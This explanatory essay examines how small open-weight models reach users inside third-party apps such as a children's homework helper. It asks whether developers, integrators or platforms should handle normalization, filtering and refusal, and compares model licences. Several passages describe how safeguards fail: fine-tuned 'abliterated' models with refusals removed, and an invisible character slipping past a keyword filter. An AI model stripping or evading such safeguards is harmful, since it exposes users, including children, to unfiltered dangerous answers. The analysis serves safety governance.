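# Who is responsible for safety when a small open-weight model ships inside someone else's app

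## How a small open model reaches a user, and the three safety jobs

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which a developer sets by training the model on text. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. These models range from under 1 billion to nearly 3 trillion parameters (Gillin, 2026, *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI*). The small ones, with roughly 20 billion parameters or fewer, fit on a laptop or a phone, and companies that had no part in training them build them into apps, desktop programs and devices.

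An app built on a small open-weight model needs someone to do three safety jobs. Input normalization converts text to one standard form before anything checks it or the model reads it. Filtering uses a check outside the model to block or flag inputs or outputs. Refusal is the model's trained habit of declining a request. Three kinds of party could do these jobs. The model developer trains and releases the model. The integrator builds it into an app and offers the app to users. A platform provides a way to get or run the model or the app, such as a website that hosts models, the software that loads them, an operating system or an app store. None of them controls the whole route from model to user, and each can assume that another is doing a given job.

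### From the developer's weights to the phone

A hypothetical small company wants to sell a homework helper app for children aged 11 to 14. The app should work offline and cost the company nothing per question, so the company puts a 3-billion-parameter open model on the phone itself.

The developer of that model trained it in two broad stages. The model first learned to continue text from an enormous collection. It then learned from examples of good replies, which usually include refusals of harmful requests, and its own refusals come mostly from this second stage. They are stored in the weights along with everything else the model has learned, so nobody can tell what it will decline by reading the file. The developer publishes the weights with a licence and usually a model card, which describes the model's training, tests, limits and intended use, but seldom publishes the training data.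 Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source AI requires. An integrator who wants to know what a model will refuse has to trust the card or test the model.

The weights may change hands several times before they reach the app. Someone may fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new data, perhaps worked school exercises that teach it to explain a method instead of just giving the answer. Fine-tuning changes the same weights that produce the model's refusals, so it can weaken those refusals even if nobody intends it to. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, noted in a 2024 report on open weights that customizing a model takes much less skill and computing power than training one, and that people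 can use fine-tuning to remove safeguards and then share the altered model. People do this openly on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. One list there included a derivative of Meta's Llama with "uncensored" and "abliterated" in its name (the second word is slang for a model whose refusals someone has removed). It had 36,600 downloads and appeared alongside ordinary releases from Microsoft and Google.

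The model then has to fit on the phone. Developers commonly release models with 16 bits (two bytes) per weight, so a model with 3 billion weights takes up about 6 gigabytes, which is too much for most phones. Quantization shrinks the model by storing each weight with fewer bits. At 4 bits per weight, the same model needs about 1.5 gigabytes, plus some overhead. This introduces rounding error in nearly every weight, so the quantized model differs slightly from the one the developer tested. theCUBE Research's *State of Open Models in 2026* advises companies to test quantized versions independently, since their behaviour and security may differ from the original's.

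Often neither the developer nor the integrator does this conversion. Hugging Face's spring report on the site's activity (2026) describes individuals and small collectives who quantize, adapt and redistribute other people's models, and who now decide a good part of what ordinary users can run. Unsloth, a community account that publishes quantized builds, was the third-largest source of derivative models in the company's summer report, as quoted by Constellation Research. According to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of the same report, Alibaba's Qwen team had published 54 of the 28,531 conversions of its models into GGUF, a file format that local software reads. That figure is second-hand and deserves some caution, but if it is right, a company that searches for a phone-sized Qwen will mostly find files made by people outside the Qwen team. These converters don't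 fit neatly into any of the three roles, because they can alter a model's refusals without having trained the model or having any users of their own.

A model hub stores all these versions and helps people find them. In June 2026, Hugging Face added a filter that shows only the models that will run on a given chip (Hugging Face, 2026). The model then needs a runtime, the software that loads the weights and generates text. *The state of open source AI models in 2025* (Clyburn, 2026) describes the usual path as downloading a model from a hub and running it in an engine such as Ollama. Another widely used runtime, llama.cpp, started in March 2023 as one programmer's attempt to run a 4-bit model on a MacBook. He wrote in its first notes that he had put it together in an evening and had no idea whether it worked correctly (quoted in Willison, 2026, *ggml.ai joins Hugging Face to ensure the long-term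 progress of Local AI*). The company behind llama.cpp joined Hugging Face in February 2026, and Nvidia bought Hugging Face that September for nearly $13 billion. Nvidia therefore owns the hub, backs a leading runtime and makes many of the chips.

The integrator writes a system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation. For the homework helper, the integrator might tell the model that it is talking to a child, and instruct it not to write whole essays and to point a pupil in distress to an adult. The integrator also designs the screens and packages the model, runtime and prompt as one app, which an app store then distributes.

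### One message through the app

A pupil asks the app what happens if you mix bleach and ammonia, and why. The question could be chemistry homework or a dare. The pupil copied it from a web page, and the page's formatting left an invisible character in the middle of the word "ammonia".

Normalization comes first and removes the stray character. If the app skips this step, a filter that looks for "ammonia" will find no match, even though the pupil can still read the word. The input filter then checks the cleaned text. It may be a list of words and patterns or a guard model, which is a separate model trained to classify text as allowed or not. A good filter should probably let this question through, because the correct answer is a safety warning.

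The chat template comes next. It joins the system prompt, the earlier conversation and the new message into the single string of text that the model reads, using a fixed layout with special markers for where each speaker's turn begins and ends. The developer trained the model, including its refusals, on one layout. If an app uses a different one, the model will still answer, but under conditions the developer may never have tested. The template usually comes with the model file, so whoever converts the file can change it.

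The model then writes a reply, which may explain that the mixture gives off toxic gas, refuse a reasonable question, or give more detail than a twelve-year-old should have. An output filter checks the reply before the pupil sees it and can withhold or replace it. The last step is the screen, where the integrator decides whether to add a warning or a button for reporting a bad answer.

An app can work without several of these steps. A template, a model and a screen are enough for a demonstration that looks finished. Of the three safety jobs, only refusal comes with the downloaded model, and the other two are missing unless someone adds them.

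| Step | Who can change it before release | Who can repair it after release |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization | The integrator, or a runtime or operating system that offers it | The integrator, with an app update |
| Input filter | The integrator, perhaps using a developer's guard model | The integrator, with an app update |
| Chat template and system prompt | The developer writes the template, a converter can alter it, the integrator writes the prompt | The integrator, with an app update |
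| Model and its refusals | The developer, and anyone who fine-tunes or quantizes the weights | The developer can publish new weights, but the integrator has to adopt them |
| Output filter | The integrator, perhaps using a developer's guard model | The integrator, with an app update |
| Screen | The integrator, within the app store's rules | The integrator; the store can stop offering the app |

Almost every repair in the right-hand column requires the integrator to release an update and the user to install it. This includes repairs to the runtime, because an app of this kind normally carries its own copy. If the homework company closes, the app on the pupil's phone stays as it was after the last update.

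In an offline app, only the pupil can see what happens at each step. The integrator could have the app save conversations and send them when the phone reconnects, but many buyers choose such an app because a child's questions stay on the phone. The model's developer receives nothing and may not know that the app exists. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) notes that outsiders can monitor models on local hardware less well than hosted ones, or not at all. It lists this among the risks of running models locally, and privacy and control among the benefits. Mozilla's report opens with a case where running locally is plainly a good choice, in which farmers in East Africa photograph a cassava leaf and a model on the phone gives a diagnosis without a signal.

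### The same message sent to an online service

Suppose the pupil types the question into a chatbot that a large developer runs on its own servers. The message goes through much the same steps, but one company controls all of them, so it has a way to notice a failure and fix it for every user. Solaiman and colleagues give the example of GPT-4, which OpenAI stores, hosts and maintains. If staff learn on Monday that an invisible character defeats the input filter, they can correct the normalization that night, and every user has the repair on Tuesday without installing anything. They can also search whatever records they keep for earlier cases and suspend an account that keeps probing. This control doesn't make the service safe by itself. NTIA notes that people also get around the safeguards of closed models, with cleverly worded prompts or by fine-tuning through the developer's own interface.

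As a middle course, an integrator can run an open-weight model on a server it owns or rents and have the phone app connect to it. The integrator then regains most of its ability to monitor and fix the model, but the app no longer works offline and users lose some privacy. Open weights make it possible for a model to run with nobody monitoring it, but this happens only if the integrator chooses to run the model on the phone.

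Online services can also mislead an integrator about what it is getting. Solaiman and colleagues warn that an interface can hide extra layers on top of a model, such as content filters, which can skew people's idea of how the model performs. A company that downloads the weights because the model behaved carefully in a web demonstration may not get the layers that produced that behavior.

The developer also cannot recall the weights, because a downloaded model is a file that people can run without anyone's permission. NTIA's report says that developers who release weights cannot withdraw access or moderate use, and that removing a model from a hub leaves every existing copy in place for people to share by other means. For example, the French company Mistral AI released its Mixtral 8x7B model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that has no central server to shut down.

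NTIA wrote mainly about large models and gave models under 10 billion parameters as an example of what its analysis of added risk left out. But its reasoning about recall applies more strongly to small models. The report observes that large models and heavily used ones tend to run in commercial data centres, where a legal takedown demand can be sent to the operator. When a 1.5-gigabyte model file is stored on a few hundred thousand phones, there is no comparable operator to receive the demand.

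### Small models in use in late 2026

Hugging Face hosts more than 3 million public models, and Qwen alone has more than 170,000 derivatives, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), a Chinese news account of the autumn report that Hugging Face released at the end of November. Qwen comes in many sizes, mostly under permissive licences, and has become the usual starting point for other people's versions. Two popular recent releases were a little too big to count as small. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, released in August, collected nearly 19,000 likes in under three months, and Meta's Muse-Glimmer-30B had 1.25 million downloads. Among smaller models, the Hugging Face listing that included the altered Llama showed 6.74 million downloads for the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, which reads images as well as text, and 884,000 for Microsoft's 4-billion-parameter Phi-4-mini. The tiny SmolLM2-135M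 had 1.78 million.

The most frequently quoted statistic is that models with fewer than 1 billion parameters account for 83% of all downloads ever made from the site, though theCUBE Research notes that this covers only repositories that declare a size. It is also weaker evidence about apps like the homework helper than it seems. The most striking count is for all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which drew about 1.55 billion downloads in seven months of 2026. It is an embedding model, which turns text into numbers for use in search, and it cannot hold a conversation, so it has no requests to refuse. Small models have a more modest lead at the sizes that chat apps use. In Hugging Face's spring report, which compares the ten most popular models in each size class, the typical one with 1 to 9 billion parameters had only about four times the downloads of the typical one above 100 billion.

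Download counts are a poor guide to the number of users, and they can't show how many phones carry a small open model inside someone else's app. Automated systems inflate the totals by fetching the same small files repeatedly, and according to AI World, which publishes analyses of Hugging Face data, some people download a model many times to raise its ranking. The counts also miss people who get a model bundled in an app. The homework company downloads its model once, and the app store then delivers that copy to every customer without the hub counting any of them.

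In Mozilla's 2026 developer survey, 79% of respondents used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. Open models reached production less often than closed ones, by 12 percentage points, which Mozilla attributes to weaker tooling rather than weaker models. When asked about difficulties with open models, 26% of respondents named security, privacy or compliance, and 24% named ongoing maintenance and updates. If an app runs on the phone, fixes reach the user only through such maintenance.

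## The arguments for giving the work to the developer, the integrator or the platform

Writers on open models disagree about who should do most of the safety work. Some say the developer and others say the integrator or the platforms, though hardly anyone wants one party to do everything. One argument for giving the work to the integrator is that fixes reach a phone through the integrator's updates.

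### The developer

A developer trains a model once, and thousands of apps may then use it. If the model in the homework helper gives children dangerous advice, the developer can retrain it, and every integrator that adopts the new version benefits without employing a safety specialist. In *Principles for product liability with application to AI*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one contributor argued that changing a product's design once spares a huge number of users from having to be constantly careful. The contributor thought this often works well against mistakes but badly against malice, because someone who means harm can study the safeguard and look for a way around it.

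Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, want developers who release weights to put as much effort into safety as into releases. They describe how OpenAI delayed its open-weight model gpt-oss in July 2025 for more testing. The company fine-tuned the model to carry out malicious tasks and released it after concluding that it was not substantially more dangerous than existing models. A small integrator could hardly run a test like that. But within weeks DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations, so the public could only trust the companies that the releases were safe.

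The main objections to giving the work to the developer are that the developer doesn't know what an app is for, and that someone else can undo its safety training by fine-tuning. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, accept both points. They think a developer is unlikely to foresee every modification, and that holding it responsible for all of them could make it too restrictive. They still expect rules on developers to be necessary, partly because developers generally have the resources to act. Another reply to the fine-tuning objection is that developers could make refusals harder to remove. Özcan and colleagues favour more research on this, but acknowledge critics who say current methods damage useful abilities or are too easy to get around.

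The developer may also lack a financial reason to do the work. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a provider that sells access to one model to several competing firms. If the provider collects *n* examples for safety training and a firm collects *k* of its own, the firm's product benefits from *k* + *n*^ρ examples. The exponent ρ lies between 0 and 1 because general examples help a particular app less than its own do. Every firm gains from the provider's work, but the provider recovers only part of that gain through its fees, so it may invest less than would be best for the industry.

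Tsoy's model assumes that the firms pay. If the provider has no bargaining power, roughly the position of a developer that gives its weights away, the same formulas give no safety investment beyond the baseline. This probably exaggerates the problem, since real developers care about their reputations, which the main version of the model leaves out. Still, the fact that one fix serves every app gives everyone else a much better reason to want the developer to do the work than it gives the developer to do it.

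### The integrator

In *Responsibility follows control* (2026), Dries Buytaert, who founded the open-source website-building system Drupal, argues that responsibility for harm should fall on whoever controlled the relevant choices. In his account of open weights, the developer controls training, testing and release. A model hub controls what it displays about a file's origin and which security checks it runs. The integrator decides what data and tools the model can reach, which actions need a person's approval and what the app records.

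Buytaert compares this with road safety. Manufacturers certify that their cars meet government standards, drivers must pass a test, and in many states a bar can be liable for serving a visibly drunk customer who later hurts someone. He likewise wants each party to have duties, but his rule would give the integrator most of the work in an app like the homework helper, because the integrator chooses the audience, the prompt, the filters and the screen.

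The integrator also has information about the model's use that the model lacks. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, give the example of a phishing email, which is an ordinary email with a link to a harmful page. The model that writes the email has no access to the page, so it could reliably avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all. They also note that a model lacks the information to tell whether a task is part of a pupil's homework, while the company that sells a homework helper can assume that it is. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, explain that safety engineers have traditionally considered the setting too, for example by assessing a self-driving vehicle against the roads, speed limits and weather it will meet.

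Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for content that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children, and want models to refuse to produce it. *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (Cullen, 2024), a reply to their essay, differs from it less than the titles suggest. It argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that blanket statements either way are unhelpful.

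A more practical objection is that the integrator may be one person working alone, who can write a system prompt but has no team to attack the model and cannot see its training data. Williams and colleagues warn that companies which modify a model may be unable to find or reduce the risks if they know too little about it. One reply is that an integrator who cannot test an open-ended chatbot still decides whether to ship one. The homework company, for example, could restrict its app to set exercises. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) sensibly limits this reply. Under its approach, liability for each layer of a system can go to whoever controls that layer, and owning the finished product does not by itself make a company responsible for layers it cannot control.

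### The platform

Legal scholars have made a version of the platform argument about online shopping. *Products Liability in the Digital Age* (Sharkey, 2022) describes courts that hold online marketplaces liable for harmful products because the marketplaces are well placed to prevent the harm. Spier and Van Loo (2025) add that platforms can have financial reasons to tolerate bad actors and can use automated monitoring to stop them. They conclude that economics does not justify a broad shield against liability.

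For small models, the appeal of giving the work to the platform is speed. If a phone's operating system supplied one model and one filter to every app, its maker could fix all the apps overnight, including those whose integrators had gone out of business. This works only for components that apps share, and the homework helper ships with its own runtime and weights. Narayanan and Kapoor propose requiring anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to monitor and report misuse, but that rule would not cover the homework helper, because it runs offline.

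Giving the work to the platform also concentrates power, because a company that supplies the filter for every app decides what all those apps can discuss. Buytaert has a similar worry about regulation. He fears that rules only the largest labs can satisfy would protect them from competition and leave organisations dependent on a handful of providers. A platform's rules also don't cover software that people install without a platform, such as a desktop program from its maker's website. Supporters can reply that a filter on most phones is worth having even if some desktop programs escape it, but this doesn't address the concentration of power.

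### The least-cost avoider

The economics of accidents offers one way to choose between the parties. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed the idea of the least-cost avoider in the early 1970s, partly in an article with Jon Hirschoff, *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (1972). In its simplest form, the idea assigns liability to the party who could have prevented the accident at the lowest cost. *Least-Cost Avoidance* (Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa, 2007) applies it to accidents that either of two parties could prevent alone. If two barges are about to collide, for example, only one needs to change course. The idea is less helpful when both parties need to take care.

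Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa also show how the rule can fail. If neither captain knows which of them a court would hold liable, each has a reason to leave the turning to the other, because care by one lowers the expected liability of both. They call this a tragedy of common safety. Something similar can happen when a developer expects integrators to add filters and integrators expect the developer to have trained the model well. They propose fining anyone who omits a required precaution, whether or not an accident follows, but they assume an ideal regulator that industry has not captured.

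A safety requirement can also make a product less safe if it applies to the wrong party. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, modelled a developer that adds some safety to a product and an integrator that adds more. The two share revenue that rises with the product's total safety. Suppose each earns 1 for every unit of safety in the product and pays the square of the amount it adds. Without regulation, each adds 0.5, the product reaches 1.0, and the developer makes 1.0 minus 0.25, or 0.75. If a law requires the integrator to ensure at least 0.8, the developer can make 0.8 by adding nothing and leaving the integrator to meet the requirement alone, which lowers the product's safety from 1.0 to 0.8.

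Laufer and colleagues find that suitable standards for both the developer and the integrator work better than standards for only one of them. Tsoy's model, which uses a different cost structure and includes competition between the firms, does not produce the backfire. In both models, the developer earns money from the integrators' products, so neither fits free weights well. A developer that earns nothing from the homework helper has no such investment to withdraw.

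Segal (2026), in *The Cheapest Cost Avoider is Dead*, thinks the cheapest cost avoider principle misleads courts in cases about AI. A doctor or loan officer who uses an AI system often looks like the person who could most easily have prevented an injury, but has little control over the system that caused it. Segal would place liability on whoever can best observe and manage risk across the whole system, based on signs such as control over the training data and the monitoring. With a small model on a phone, these signs don't all point to the same party, because the developer controlled the training data but possibly nobody monitors the model.

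### The end-to-end argument

Network engineers faced a similar question about where to put a function. Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984), in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, argued that if a function can be implemented completely and correctly only with the application's knowledge, the network cannot fully provide it. Their main example is a program that copies a file between two computers. The file can be damaged on a disk or in memory as well as in transit, so the program would have to check the result even if the network were perfect. It calculates a checksum, a short number derived from the file's contents, on each computer and retries the transfer if the two differ. A more reliable network only makes retries less frequent.

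"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" describes a case at M.I.T. in which programmers relied too much on a lower layer. The network checked data on each hop between gateway computers, so the programmers assumed that transmission was reliable, but nothing protected the data while it sat inside a gateway. One faulty gateway swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes, and over time it corrupted some of an operating system's source files. The owners had to find the errors by comparing the files with old printed listings. An integrator makes a similar mistake if it reads that a model has had safety training and assumes that the quantized copy in its app will refuse what the original refused.

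Saltzer and colleagues did not present this as an absolute rule, and warned designers to identify the ends with care. In a live phone call, the network can drop a little sound because the listener can ask the speaker to repeat it, but someone playing back a recorded message can't ask. A programmer who runs a model on her own laptop is in much the same position as the listener on the call, since she can question a strange answer. A twelve-year-old often can't tell that an answer is strange, so the app has to check the reply before the pupil sees it.

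The end-to-end argument also depends on whether the people at the ends can be trusted. Moors's *A critical review of “End-to-end arguments in system design”* treats trust as a criterion for deciding where a function should go. Clark returned to the subject in 2000. By then, according to Rickard's *The End-to-End Principle in System Design*, the internet had many users who might not care about other people's interests. Leaving safety to the app does not protect against an integrator who wants to sell a chatbot that refuses nothing.

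### The two principles applied to each job

Input normalization suits the least-cost rule well, because one party can do it for everyone and doing it twice adds nothing. A runtime or an operating system could probably do it with the least effort. But Persian spelling uses an invisible character inside ordinary words, so a platform that deleted every invisible character would damage correct text. Under the end-to-end argument, the integrator should decide, because it knows what its users write. A possible compromise follows the computer scientist Butler Lampson, whom Saltzer and colleagues cite. He held that a lower layer may supply a function as long as an application can always replace it with its own version. This would also ease the worry about a platform's power over filters, although a careless integrator could then switch the protection off.

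The two principles mostly lead to the same conclusion about filtering if we separate building a filter from running it. A developer can train a guard model once for much less than a thousand integrators would spend on training their own. Meta, which treats safety as a matter for the whole system, publishes one called Llama Guard. The integrator is better placed to decide what to block, because a question about drug doses is routine in an app for nurses but worrying in an app for children.

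The principles conflict most over refusal. Under the least-cost rule, the developer should handle it because it has the training data and the staff, and anyone who later alters the weights should test them again. Under the end-to-end argument, the developer's refusals are at best a partial aid, because an answer that is unsuitable for a pupil may be what a toxicologist needs. Saltzer and colleagues note that when a shared layer provides a function, applications that don't need it still bear the overhead.

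But the comparison with file transfer is weak here. A checksum catches nearly every error because there is an original file to compare with, while a safety filter has no such reference and will miss some harmful answers. If a model refuses 90 out of 100 harmful requests and an output filter catches 90% of the remaining harmful answers, one reaches the user, compared with ten if the model never refuses. The benefit is smaller if the model and the filter tend to fail on the same requests, but refusal still adds protection as well as reducing the filter's workload. The developer also does not need to know anything about the app to train the model to refuse content that is unacceptable in every app.

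### The Partnership on AI's division of tasks

The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together technology companies, academics and civil-society groups, made an early attempt to divide the work, starting with a workshop it held with GitHub in April 2024. *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* (Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang, 2024) then set out fifteen measures and named the main actors for each. Model developers are a main actor for twelve and the only main actor for seven, including filtering training data, testing for misuse and writing guidance for integrators. App developers have a main role in six, all of which they share with other actors. Hosting services have a main role in five, and companies that adapt models in one.

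More than one of the fifteen measures involves filters, which the model developer should build and the app developer should connect, adding its own. None of the measures is input normalization. App stores appear in the map of the chain but not among the four groups given tasks. Srikumar and colleagues acknowledge that small organisations may struggle to afford measures designed for one use, and warn that responsibility can get lost among so many actors.

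Later work focuses more on who should be held responsible for failures. Williams and colleagues still recommend voluntary guidance for developers and companies that modify models, but they leave out companies that use a model unchanged, which may include the homework company. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) matches five threats with the kinds of governance best suited to each. Where fine-tuning removes safeguards, its suggestions include retesting modified models and product liability for companies that deploy them. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) would similarly reduce a developer's liability when someone downstream removes the safeguards, although its example is a model people use through the developer's own interface. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), no jurisdiction has yet deliberately allocated liability along such a chain, and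 a party that could reduce harm but faces no liability is likely to spend too little on doing so.

### Facts that would decide between the positions

Much of this disagreement depends on facts that people can check, most importantly whether a model's refusals survive alteration and whether integrators follow guidance. If both are true, developers can do most of the safety work through training and advice. If neither is true, a model can reach a child with weakened refusals and no filter, even though its developer did everything the Partnership on AI asked.

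| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Do refusals survive fine-tuning and quantization? | The developer's training protects every app that uses the model | Whoever alters the weights has to test them again, and apps need filters |
| Do integrators read and follow developers' guidance? | Developers can leave filtering to integrators and advise them | Filtering needs a default that works without the integrator, or a rule that someone enforces |
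| Can a small integrator test a model well enough to notice a failure? | The integrator can reasonably answer for the finished app | It needs test results from the developer or a specialist |
| Can one filter suit many apps and still run on a phone? | A developer or platform can supply it | Integrators have to adapt filters themselves, or run them on a server |
| Can shared software normalize text without damaging legitimate writing? | A runtime or operating system can do the job | The integrator has to choose the settings |
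| Do platforms check how a model behaves inside an app? | A store or hub can stop unsafe apps or models | A listing there is little evidence of safety |
| Does a party that neglects its job face a penalty under a licence or the law? | Each party has a reason to do its share | Each can leave the work to the others |

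## What the licences require of integrators

A developer releases weights under a licence, which sets the terms for copying, changing and using the model. The licence is often the only legal document that connects the developer with the integrator. None of the licences or use policies for Llama 3.2, Gemma, gpt-oss, Qwen and Phi requires an integrator to normalize or filter anything, or to check that a model's refusals still work after fine-tuning or quantization. Several do forbid people to remove or bypass safety measures.

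### Llama and the older Gemma models

Suppose the homework company chooses the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2. Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) lets it use, change and redistribute the model for free. Companies with more than 700 million monthly users need separate permission, but the homework company has far fewer. Section 1.b requires the company to include a copy of the agreement and an attribution notice with the app, and to display "Built with Llama" somewhere such as its website or the app's screens. It also makes Meta's acceptable use policy part of the licence.

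Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, which closely follows the one for Llama 3.2, mainly lists prohibited uses, including terrorism, child exploitation, fraud, malware and self-harm. A few items concern how integrators present their products, including requirements to apply legally required age checks and to tell users about known dangers of their system. If the homework company's own tests show that the model sometimes gives bad advice about medicines, the company must warn users but may still ship the model.

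Other clauses protect Meta. Under section 3 of the licence, the company takes the model without a warranty, decides alone whether it is suitable, and accepts the risks of its outputs. In section 5.c, the company promises to indemnify Meta, which means covering the cost of anyone else's claim arising from the company's use or distribution of the model. If a parent sued Meta over an answer in the homework helper, Meta could require the homework company to cover the cost. These clauses bind only Meta and the company, because the family never agreed to them. If the company breaches the licence, Meta may end it under section 6, and the company must then delete the model.

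Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, which still cover the versions before Gemma 4, require integrators to pass on more. Section 3.1 requires the integrator to write the use restrictions into its own agreement with users as an enforceable provision, and to give anyone who receives the model a copy of Google's terms. The homework company's app is aimed at twelve-year-olds, and children can generally back out of contracts, so the company would need their parents to agree. The restrictions also cover any model trained on Gemma's outputs to perform similarly to Gemma.

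Section 3.2 bans the uses in Google's prohibited-use policy and any use that breaks the law. It also lets Google restrict use of the model, "remotely or otherwise", when Google reasonably believes someone is violating the terms. Section 3.3 makes the integrator and its users solely responsible for outputs. Section 4.4 excludes Google's liability for every kind of damages, including direct losses, as far as the law allows. The matching clause in the Llama licence excludes liability only for lost profits and indirect or punitive damages.

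Section 4.5 lets Google end the agreement if the integrator breaches it, and the integrator must then delete all copies in its possession or control. An app maker that can push updates arguably still controls the copies on its users' phones, but an offline phone would keep its copy until it next connected.

### Google's change to Apache 2.0

Google released Gemma 4 under the Apache 2.0 licence on 2 April 2026, in sizes from phone models up to 31 billion parameters. In *Gemma 4* (2026), the company said developers could now build without working through prescriptive terms of service.

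*The Apache License, Version 2.0* (Apache Software Foundation, 2004) is a standard software licence. Section 2 grants an irrevocable copyright licence and section 3 grants a patent licence, and neither limits what people may use the work for. Section 4 requires anyone who redistributes the work to include a copy of the licence, mark changed files and keep existing attribution notices. Sections 7 and 8 disclaim warranties and nearly all liability.

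Section 9 requires a redistributor to indemnify the developer only if the redistributor chooses to offer its own customers a warranty, support or similar commitment. If the homework company promises schools that its app is safe for children, it makes that promise on its own behalf and must protect Google from any resulting claims. The Llama indemnity is much broader, because it covers third-party claims whether or not the integrator made any promises.

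By adopting Apache 2.0, Google gave up section 3.2 of its older terms, which banned certain uses, made obeying the law a condition of the licence, and let Google restrict use remotely. Integrators no longer have to write use restrictions into their own agreements. Google also lost its general right to end the licence over a breach, because the only termination clause in Apache 2.0 ends the patent licence of anyone who sues over patents. An integrator that ignores the notice rules in section 4 of Apache 2.0 may still infringe copyright, if copyright covers model weights. The licence has no clause about a model's outputs, but section 7 leaves the integrator with the risks of using the work.

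The right to restrict use remotely was probably the smallest loss, because Google could have used it only on servers that it or a cooperative host controlled, not on a Gemma file on a phone. The rule about passing on restrictions mattered more, although an integrator can still put the same restrictions in its own terms.

Google's *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy* is therefore not part of the licence for downloaded copies of Gemma 4. The policy bound integrators through section 3.2 of the older terms, and Apache 2.0 does not refer to it. An unofficial guide to Gemma 4, *Official baseline before you make a business decision*, reports that Google still publishes a prohibited-use page alongside the licence. The guide advises companies to include that page in their legal review.

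People who use Gemma 4 through Google's servers still have to follow use restrictions. In *GEMMA API. Important question*, a thread on Google's developer forum, Dawid_M asked which rules covered a hobby project. Someone, apparently from Google staff, replied that access through the API falls under Google's service terms and a prohibited-use policy, and contrasted this with downloading and hosting the weights.

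The page where an integrator finds a model can easily mislead it about the licence. For one of Google's 2026 models, NVIDIA lists Apache 2.0, the Gemma terms, the prohibited-use policy and a licence of NVIDIA's own. In *Missing Apache 2.0 LICENSE File*, the user namton1727 pointed out that Google's repository for a small Gemma 4 model carried an Apache 2.0 label but no copy of the licence, which redistributors have to supply. *Unlocking the Weights*, by the law firm Cooley, advises companies to check the licensing history of weights they get through an intermediary.

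### Policies published beside a permissive licence

An open-source licence cannot include a list of banned uses, because the open-source definition, whose ten points Mozilla lists, does not allow a licence to discriminate against fields of endeavour. A developer that wants both can publish the restrictions as a separate document.

The model gpt-oss-20b, which is near the upper size limit for a small model, comes with both the Apache 2.0 licence and a usage policy, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). OpenAI's help pages describe the rights under the licence as subject to that policy. But OpenAI's *USAGE POLICY* is two sentences long and requires only compliance with applicable law. OpenAI offers no technical support for deployments on other people's hardware.

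Alibaba released earlier Qwen models under Apache 2.0, but it also has a separate *Usage Policy* that covers its open-source models and online services and treats use as consent. Section 3.2 bans ghostwriting and cheating in education, and section 4 requires users to be adults or have parental consent. The homework company's instruction to the model not to write whole essays would help it comply with section 3.2, but it would also need to make sure that users who are minors have parental consent.

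The penalties in Alibaba's policy include warnings, content removal and account restrictions, which suit an online service better than a file on a phone. Someone using the homework helper offline has no account for Alibaba to suspend. Such policies developed largely around hosted models. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) describes how OpenAI, Cohere and AI21 Labs recommended in 2022 that organisations publish usage guidelines against harms such as spam and fraud. In *Model Governance*, Alibaba places responsibility on the people and organisations that deploy Qwen.

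Microsoft released Phi-4-mini under the MIT licence. Anyone may use, change and sell copies as long as they keep the copyright and permission notice. The licence disclaims all warranties and liability, bans no uses and contains no termination clause.

Meta has also moved to a permissive licence, Apache 2.0, for the slightly larger Muse Glimmer (*Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, Meta's model card, August 2026). The card has only the placeholder "[link]" where the usage policy should be. It also lists any use that Apache 2.0 prohibits as out of scope, but Apache 2.0 prohibits no particular use. Amanda Brock, the head of the industry group OpenUK, called Muse Glimmer's licensing "markedly different from Llama" (quoted in Saini, 2026, *Meta's Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers*).

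Meta and Alibaba have written custom licences for their largest open models. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes limited commercial terms for a model with 816 billion parameters. Alibaba's licence for its 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen3.8 model sets a $50 million revenue limit for competing businesses that host models or sell coding assistants, according to Forkast's *Open Weights, Closed Revenue Ceiling* (2026). A small model shipped in an app is more likely to have a permissive licence, possibly with an accompanying policy.

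| Model and terms | Forbidden uses | What the integrator passes on | Outputs and warranty | What the developer may do on breach | Duty to normalize, filter or preserve refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2: community licence, including use policy | A long list of harmful and illegal uses | Licence, notice, "Built with Llama" | Integrator accepts the risks and indemnifies Meta; no warranty | End the licence and require deletion | None, but nobody may intentionally remove safety measures |
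| Gemma before version 4: Gemma terms, including use policy | Listed uses and anything unlawful | Use restrictions as an enforceable term, copy of the terms, notices | Integrator and users are responsible; no warranty | Restrict use, end the agreement and require deletion | None, but nobody may try to get around safety filters |
| Gemma 4: Apache 2.0 | None | Licence and notices | Integrator accepts the risks of use; no warranty | No general right to end the licence | None |
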